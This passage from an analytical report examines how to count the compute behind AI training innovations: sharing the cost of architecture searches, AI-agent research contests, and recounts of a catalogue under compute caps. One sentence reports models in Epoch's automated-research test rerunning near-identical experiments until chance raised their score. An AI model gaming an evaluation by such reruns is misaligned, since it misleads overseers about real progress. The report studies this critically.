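| 1 | 2.91 × 10²¹ | 283 times |
| 10 | 2.91 × 10²⁰ | 28 times |
| 100 | 2.91 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 2.91 × 10¹⁸ | 28% |
| 10,000 | 2.91 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8% |

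The big Transformer needed 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the same quality, so each training run saves 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training about 500 translation models would save as much compute as the search used.

Using the search's design for a single large model can avoid more emissions than the search produced. Google used the design for Meena, a chatbot that took 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Patterson and colleagues calculate that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times those of the search. They assume that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted about 50% more than Meena's 96.4 tonnes. In their translation comparison, however, the ordinary Transformer used only a third more energy. If that ratio held for Meena, the saving would be 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

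An equal split works badly when the runs differ this much in size. If Meena and one translation model were the only users, each would be assigned half of the search compute, which is 141 times the translation model's own compute. Splitting the search in proportion to each model's compute would add 2.6% to both models' totals.

The right rule depends on the purpose of the estimate:

- For the compute used to develop the design, count S in full and do not divide by n. Later use does not change what the search took.
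- For a compute cap, also count S in full, because the developer has to complete the search before anyone can reuse the result.
- For the footprint of one later model, use a share of S. Charging all of it to the first user makes sense only if that user commissioned the search and nobody else is likely to use the result.
- For a developer deciding today whether to adopt the design, count nothing, since the decision cannot change a search that is already over.

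Patterson and colleagues compare the search to the computer simulations used to design an efficient light bulb. Adding the simulations' full footprint to every bulb sold would overcount it, but if every buyer counts zero, the accounts omit it entirely. Dividing the footprint into shares avoids both errors but requires an estimate of n, which is difficult to make for a published design. By 2021, developers had made more than 4,000 copies of the code for two families of image models found by search, but one copy can lead to many training runs or to none.

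### Searches run by AI agents

AI agents now run searches in which they read papers, write code and choose the next experiment. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a case with public logs. The company, which develops AI models and research tools, gave a public contest to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The task was to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H200 chips, Claude Code reached that error in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

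Prime Intellect does not count accepted changes, but it lists the components of each agent's best recipe. Claude Code's recipe has nine active components and Codex's has 15, including simple settings such as a learning rate. The logs support several estimates of the compute used per change.

| Measure | H200 hours |
|---|---|
| One trial | 1.4 |
| The 8 to 31 runs behind a validated result | 11–43 |
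| Whole search divided by Claude Code's 9 components | 1,560 |
| Whole search divided by Codex's 15 components | 930 |

The first two rows leave out the failed attempts. The last two include them, but they make Codex look more efficient even though its recipe was worse, at 2,950 steps. Dividing by the number of components makes a search look more efficient when its recipe contains unnecessary ones. When Claude Code tested its recipe by removing components, it found that some were harmful. Dropping them saved about 20 steps but raised the compute per accepted change, because fewer components remained. The total compute for the search, reported with the improvement it achieved, is more informative.

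Many of the accepted changes were also other people's ideas. The agents took several of the most useful ones from human entries to the same contest, and the researchers stepped in about 100 times. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. That round had no accepted changes, so its compute per accepted change is undefined.

By the reuse formula, a saving of 60 steps, or 2%, offsets the compute used in the search only after about half a million runs of this size. The contest gives no evidence that the same 2% would carry over to a run like DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, but if it did, it would save 53,000 GPU hours, almost four times what the search used.

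The agents themselves also used compute. They processed 23.9 billion tokens, many of them cached so that the system could reuse earlier computation. The sizes of the models are not public. If each had 100 billion active parameters and nothing had been cached, processing those tokens would have taken 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the experiments took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so an estimate that covers only training runs could miss a noticeable part of the total.

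Prime Intellect later repeated the contest with 18 models. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each on eight H200s. The table converts the times in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* to GPU hours, assuming all eight chips stayed busy.

| Model | Steps after one day (192 GPU hours) | Best result | GPU hours for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 1,670 |
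| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 557 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 691 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 1,171 |

Kimi K3 matched the earlier record of 2,930 steps with about a twentieth of the GPU hours. This comparison overstates its advantage, because the 14,000 hours spent on the earlier record covered two agents and several rounds, and the later models may have had better public records to start from. The table also shows only each model's best attempt. The 18 models made 153 runs, an average of eight or nine each, and the total should include the compute for all of them.

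### Compute required depends on who chooses the experiments

The contest mixes skill at choosing experiments with skill at writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, separates the two. A human or a model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100.

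They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. To compare a model with that baseline, they take the lower of the two final scores and measure how much compute each needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A result that took the best expert 40 hours would take Opus 5.5 about 17 hours, or between 9 and 35 across the interval.

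The compute required to develop an innovation therefore depends on who is searching and what they already know, so an estimate has to state both. The estimate will also go out of date, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The human baseline also counts only the best expert's attempt, at 40 GPU hours. Tasks had an average of three experts each, so finding the best attempt could take up to 120 GPU hours. The figure for Opus 5.5 is an average over repeated attempts. The 2.3 figure therefore understates how much a laboratory would save by using the model if it cannot tell in advance which expert will do best.

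Dividing the catalogue's estimates by 2.3 would be a mistake, however, because the tasks give quick feedback on a single chip, whereas most of the compute for an innovation such as load balancing went into a few large comparisons. Better judgement might make some of those runs unnecessary, but TasteVal does not test that. Its multiplier measures time saved on the same chip, so it also does not show that a developer could manage with fewer chips under a hardware cap.

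### Searches that find nothing

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Humans had recently published that method, but neither model had seen it. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

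The test does not support dividing 3,000 hours by 15% to estimate that Sol would need 20,000 hours to match the human method, because a search that no longer produces good ideas can use any amount of compute without improving. Owen and Bye also found that both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. These reruns count toward the compute used but brought the models no closer to a new method. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not fully match its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

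The search produced no innovation, so its 6,000 hours can't be assigned to one, but a laboratory that relies on such searches still has to spend those hours. If one search in ten succeeded, each success would take 30,000 GPU hours on average, even though the log of the successful search would list only 3,000.

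## Testing whether conclusions survive other counting rules

Counting failed searches can raise the compute estimate for one successful innovation tenfold. An error of that size would make a comparison between two methods unreliable, but a conclusion drawn from dozens of innovations might still hold. Barnett draws several such conclusions from the catalogue, and its table has enough detail to test them under other counting rules.

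Among the 27 innovations with a compute figure, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett finds that capping researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and that capping them at eight H100s would have had about the same effect.

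### Recounting the compute cap

GPT-2's training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that cap, 21 of the 36 innovations pass, or 58%. Nine of the 21 pass because Barnett marks their compute as negligible. Without those nine, 12 of 27 pass, or 44%. Both results fit the phrase "about half", though only the first is a majority.

The catalogue omits unpublished runs, so the next table multiplies its figures by 10 and by 40. Ten is close to the ratio of research compute to ablation compute in the Moshi project. Forty is the ratio of total compute to final-run compute for Moshi's main model, which is too high for ablations but works as an extreme case.

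| Cap (FLOP) | Published figures | Figures × 10 | Figures × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ | 21 of 36 (58%) | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) |
| 2 × 10²² | 25 (69%) | 21 (58%) | 15 (42%) |
| 2 × 10²³ | 35 (97%) | 25 (69%) | 23 (64%) |

The count in the first row falls slowly because the figures are widely spread. The largest is about 200,000 times the smallest, and only six of the 27 lie between 2 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying every figure by ten therefore pushes only six innovations over the cap, and raising the multiplier from 10 to 40 pushes two more over. The figures are closer together higher up, with ten between 2 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the same tenfold correction removes ten innovations at the highest cap.

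Small changes to the GPT-2 cap also affect the count. Two figures are just below the cap, at 1.85 and 1.91 × 10²¹ FLOP, and two are just above it, both at 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. Raising the cap from 1.8 to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP increases the count from 19 to 23.

Most of the analyst's other choices change the result very little. Merging the rows on multi-token prediction, fill-in-the-middle and 8-bit arithmetic leaves 20 of 32 innovations under the cap, or 63%. The broader merger into 26 rows leaves 15, or 58%. Halving every figure, which is roughly the effect of counting no baselines toward any innovation, puts 23 of the original 36 under the cap. Adding DeepSeek's later test to the figure for load balancing changes nothing, because load balancing is already over the cap.

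The period of the cap matters more. One of Barnett's examples is a cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month. Eighteen of the 36 innovations fit within one month's allowance, and 25 fit if a developer uses a whole year's allowance on one innovation.

### The floor under the count

The count never falls below 25%, whatever the multiplier, because nine entries are listed as negligible and treated as zero. At least one of them should not be zero. The tests of PTD-P, the method for training on thousands of chips, probably took at least 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which exceeds the GPT-2 cap before any multiplier is applied.

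The floor disappears if the other negligible entries get a figure too. Barnett lists a hardware capacity for seven of them. Suppose each of the seven teams tested its method for one hour at half that capacity, and that SentencePiece, which has no listed capacity, used almost no compute. Then 20 of the 36 innovations pass at the published figures, 13 when the figures are multiplied by 10, and 9 when they are multiplied by 40. The one-hour guess is crude, but it shows that the table's 36% for the fortyfold case relies on treating small amounts of compute as zero.

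The recount of the hardware cap has a different weakness, which is missing data. Eight H100s have a capacity of about 8,000 TFLOP/s, and 14 of the 23 innovations with a listed capacity (61%) are at or below that. The other 13 innovations have no listed capacity, and they include nine of the eleven with the most compute. If all nine exceeded the cap, the share at or below it would be 14 of 32, or 44%.

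At 40% utilisation, eight H100s need about a year to perform 10²³ FLOP, so a patient team could probably still do many of the nine projects. But DeepSeek's larger test of multi-token prediction used models with 228.7 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one takes 3.7 terabytes of memory, more than the 0.64 terabytes that eight H100s have.

### What the growth trend measures

A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the catalogue's 27 figures gives growth of 2.56-fold a year, almost the same as Barnett's 2.53. Changing individual figures affects this rate, but multiplying every figure by the same number does not.

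| Change to the data | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Leave out the five innovations DeepSeek developed | 2.4 |
| Leave out all eight entries from 2024 | 2.1 |
| Add DeepSeek's later test to load balancing | 2.7 |
| Count only the speed tests for tensor parallelism | 2.9 |
| Add a test of 10²² FLOP to every entry | 1.3 |

The second row addresses a limitation that Barnett points out, that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. It makes little difference here.

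The last row matters most, because the older papers mostly lack validation at scale. If every innovation had to pass the same 10²² FLOP test, the test would account for most of the compute for the early entries and little of it for the late ones, and the trend would nearly vanish. The assumption is artificial, since that is about a thousand times the compute used for all the experiments in the 2015 byte-pair encoding paper. But it is a reasonable way to estimate how much compute it takes to show that an idea works at one fixed size.

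Consistent validation could also mean a test that grows with the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites 4.2-fold annual growth in the compute of frontier training runs. If every innovation needed a test that used a fixed share of the compute of the largest run at the time, and that test made up most of the total, growth in development compute would approach 4.2-fold a year. Depending on what counts as validation, estimated growth for the same innovations can therefore range from 1.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year, a wider range than the published confidence interval.

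It is therefore hard to tell whether later innovations need more compute or later papers contain larger ablations. Barnett rules out the explanation that researchers bought more compute only because it became cheaper, since compute per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, far more slowly than compute per innovation grew. But Barnett also finds that innovations developed on larger clusters used more total compute, which is equally consistent with innovations needing more compute and with researchers filling whatever cluster they have.

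Cases where researchers returned to an old question would be better evidence, but the catalogue has few. The Chinchilla experiments on balancing model size and data used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022. Two years later, Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 used 6.60 × 10²² FLOP, over a third less, even though Meta was planning a much larger model. But Meta could build on the earlier results, so this is weak evidence against a rising need for compute.

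The trend is a poor basis for forecasts in any case. Barnett extends it to 2028 and gets a median of 10²⁴ FLOP per innovation, at which point even fairly loose caps might slow progress. The same method gives about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the start of 2028 when the fixed test is added to every entry. A fit to the entries up to 2023 would have predicted about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for mid-2024, but the median of that year's entries was ten times as high.

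Comparing compute per innovation with frontier training runs is more informative than its growth rate alone. If compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year while the largest runs grew 4.2-fold, the compute used to develop each innovation shrank by about 40% a year relative to the compute used to train the models that would adopt it.

### Adding up compute instead of counting innovations

All the catalogue's figures together come to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 45% of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final run. The published experiments behind a decade of innovations therefore took less compute than training this one model. Including unpublished runs would reverse that result if they raised the total to more than about 2.2 times the published figure.

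The paper that proposed multi-token prediction for large models accounts for 26% of the total research compute, and the eleven largest entries account for 98%. The 21 innovations that pass the GPT-2 cap make up 58% of all the innovations but used 0.5% of the compute.

This concentration also makes it risky to speak of an average innovation. The mean of the 27 figures is 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, about twenty times the median. An economist estimating how many more innovations a larger budget would produce will get very different answers depending on whether they use the mean or the median. Neither accounts for how much each innovation was worth.

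### Weighting innovations by what they gained

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a faster way of computing attention. The usual measure of an innovation's value is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain prediction error and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

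*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a 21,400-fold total gain over the LSTM for models at the 2025 frontier, which it puts at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The move to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rebalancing a factor of nearly 10. Because gains multiply, the study compares them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total. All the other innovations it measured together contribute a factor of about 2.5.

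The Transformer's experiments took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well under the cap, while the Chinchilla experiments took more than 50 times the cap. On the logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for about 68% of the gain and Chinchilla for about 23%, so the cap allows between 68% and 77%. That is better than the count of innovations suggests, but it depends almost entirely on the Transformer. Multiplying the Transformer's published compute by 40 would keep it under the cap, but multiplying it by a little over 50 would put it over, and the cap would then allow less than a tenth of the gain. The Transformer paper does not give the number of tuning runs, so nobody outside the team can rule out a multiplier that high.

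Many of the innovations that pass the cap improved efficiency very little. In the study's own experiments with a small Transformer, SwiGLU improved efficiency by 17% and RMSNorm by 9%, while AdamW made no measurable difference compared with the older Adam. The study also found that papers introducing a method report larger gains for it than later papers do.

The gains are also hard to divide among innovations, for much the same reason that a shared baseline is. When four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 were removed from a modern model one at a time, the results implied a combined gain of 3.43. Removing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. An analyst who wants a weight for each change has to choose a rule for dividing the 1.33 among them.

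Weighting by gain can also reverse the result. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, trained small models on each combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text brought a gain of a factor of 12.0, and better recipes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the progress came from text. Only two rows in the catalogue cover text selection (removing duplicate lines and finishing training on high-quality data), and both are over the GPT-2 cap.

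| How innovations are weighted | Share allowed by a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Equally | 58% |
| By compute | 0.5% |
| By gain since the LSTM | 68–77% |
| By gain since 2019, with data included | At most 34% |

The last figure is less reliable than the others. The estimate for removing duplicate lines exceeds the cap by only 38% and may be a copying error. Two rows are also a small sample of seven years of work on data. The experiment suggests that such work doesn't need much compute, since a developer could do 200 runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP under the cap. Dwarkesh also expects careful selection of text to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

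Compute-equivalent gain leaves out innovations that make larger training runs possible but don't save operations. Pipeline parallelism and ZeRO, for example, have a gain of 1, so their weight on a logarithmic scale is zero. Dwarkesh argues that much model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Counting innovations may give these methods too much weight, but a weight of zero is wrong, because nobody could have trained the frontier models without them.

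### Methods that help only at scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the gains for a developer whose runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That developer's efficiency has improved by a factor of only 155 since the LSTM, compared with 21,400 at the frontier, and it doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7.

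Counting innovations measures only whether researchers could have discovered them, but a cap on total operations also limits the models that use them. For the Chinchilla rule, the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a gain of about 9 for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and about 2 for a run of 2 × 10²¹. A developer under the GPT-2 cap could not have repeated the Chinchilla experiments, but would also have lost much less by not knowing the rule.

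Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same idea, in which a better algorithm improves a model only if there is enough training compute to take advantage of it. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that bring no benefit until someone builds more data centres.

Innovations that help mainly at scale may also take large experiments to find. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any size from those whose main benefits appear only with more compute. In tests on small models, the first group gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, while the second made the models worse, though less so at the larger of two sizes. Josephson (2025), a member of the same team, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate,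 and guesses that methods of this kind account for about 99% of the historical gain.

The Transformer counts against the first part of that conclusion. It is the most valuable innovation in the catalogue and its advantage grows with scale, yet its developers demonstrated it with less compute than was used for 23 of the 26 other innovations with a compute figure. It beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, so a small experiment was enough to show that it was better, but not how valuable it would become.

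Chinchilla fits Josephson's claim better. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule and the one it replaced perform almost equally well, so researchers limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to switch. Josephson's own example is multi-query attention, which saves memory while a model generates text. Its developer introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Its value became clear only when models grew.

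Forethought argues that if a method's advantage grows with compute, a crude version will eventually beat a well-tuned older method, so researchers with large budgets will find it without much skill. A compute cap would remove that help, delaying methods like multi-query attention more than their published compute suggests and methods like the Transformer less than theirs suggests.

All of this relies on extrapolation from very small runs, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The appendix to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests how much this matters by changing the difference between the two architectures' slopes by 25% in either direction. The estimated total gain at the 2023 frontier then ranges from about 500 to about 36,000. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain at both ends of that range, so the weights are less sensitive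 to the change than the total is.

Mixture-of-experts models are another weak point. The study assigns them a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two later papers that found that the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for runs of 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. The papers disagree on the size of the gain, but both suggest that the study attributed too little of the progress to mixture-of-experts designs. The catalogue's entry for DeepSeekMoE, one such design, is far over the cap.

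### How researchers might adapt to a cap

The catalogue's figures also allow a test of Barnett's argument that researchers would find ways to use less compute under a cap. If researchers could get every result with a tenth of the compute, 25 innovations would fall under the GPT-2 cap instead of 21. With a fortieth, 28 would, and with a hundredth, all but one. If counting unpublished runs raised the compute for each innovation about tenfold, a tenfold saving would cancel the increase and the count would return to 21.

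A tenfold saving is believable for some entries. Stopping a large run a quarter of the way through cuts its compute fourfold, and Qiu and colleagues could have tested their unsuccessful gates on much smaller models. A fiftyfold saving on the Chinchilla experiments is harder to believe, because the effect they measured is so small in small runs.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a historical argument for adaptation in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Josephson replies that small experiments have themselves become enormously larger, and that leading laboratories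 now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for one.

The catalogue's trend supports both Davidson's claim that experiments shrank relative to the frontier and Josephson's claim that they grew in absolute terms, by about 2.5-fold a year. A cap would stop the absolute growth. That hasn't happened in the past decade, so we can't tell from the historical record what would follow.

DeepSeek is the closest example of scarcity, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues note that a comparable Llama model, trained on better chips, took about eleven times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek's experiments were not small, since four of the five innovations it contributed to the catalogue took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP each. Moderate scarcity apparently led the company to look for efficient models rather than to do its research with little compute. A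 cap at GPT-2's level would be far tighter, so researchers might respond differently.

Barnett also expects scarcity to shift the search towards innovations that need little compute and suit small models. A catalogue of what well-supplied laboratories adopted contains no information about what that search would find. It also omits all of post-training and everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed for themselves. Barnett notes that post-training has usually taken much less compute than pre-training, but that this may change. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning already took 17% of the GPU hours.

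The recounts support a narrower version of Barnett's conclusion about compute caps. Under almost any counting rule, a substantial minority of these innovations could still have been developed with compute capped at GPT-2's level. Whether the cap would have slowed progress depends on which innovations those were, and the two weightings by gain give conflicting results on that question.

### A template for reporting an estimate

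Readers can repeat tests like these only if an estimate is reported with the choices behind it. The table lists the information they need for two innovations.

| Item | Transformer | Load balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute used | Compute used |
| Largest model covered | 213 million parameters | 20.9 billion active parameters |
| Runs included | 4 main runs and 18 variants | All runs in the originating paper and 4 in DeepSeek's later test |
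| Runs left out | Parsing experiments and tuning | 6 explanatory runs without token counts, final run of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sharing rule | None needed | Baselines counted in full, since no other test seems to have used them |
| Counted total | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Multiplier for unpublished runs | 1.16 to 8.7, from Moshi | 1.16 to 8.7, from Moshi |
| Range | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

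At every point in these ranges, the Transformer falls under a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and load balancing exceeds it, so uncertainty about unpublished runs does not change either result. Load balancing still exceeds the cap if DeepSeek's later test is excluded, with a total of 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.2 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² with the multiplier.

To estimate the compute required, a reader has to change more than one row. The multiplier no longer applies, because it adds runs that a better-informed team could have skipped. Instead, the reader has to specify what the team already knew and how small a test would have convinced it. For load balancing at 2.4 billion active parameters, a single pair of runs stopped a quarter of the way through would take 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is still about five times the cap, so load balancing would fall under the cap only if a much smaller model were enough to show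 that it works.
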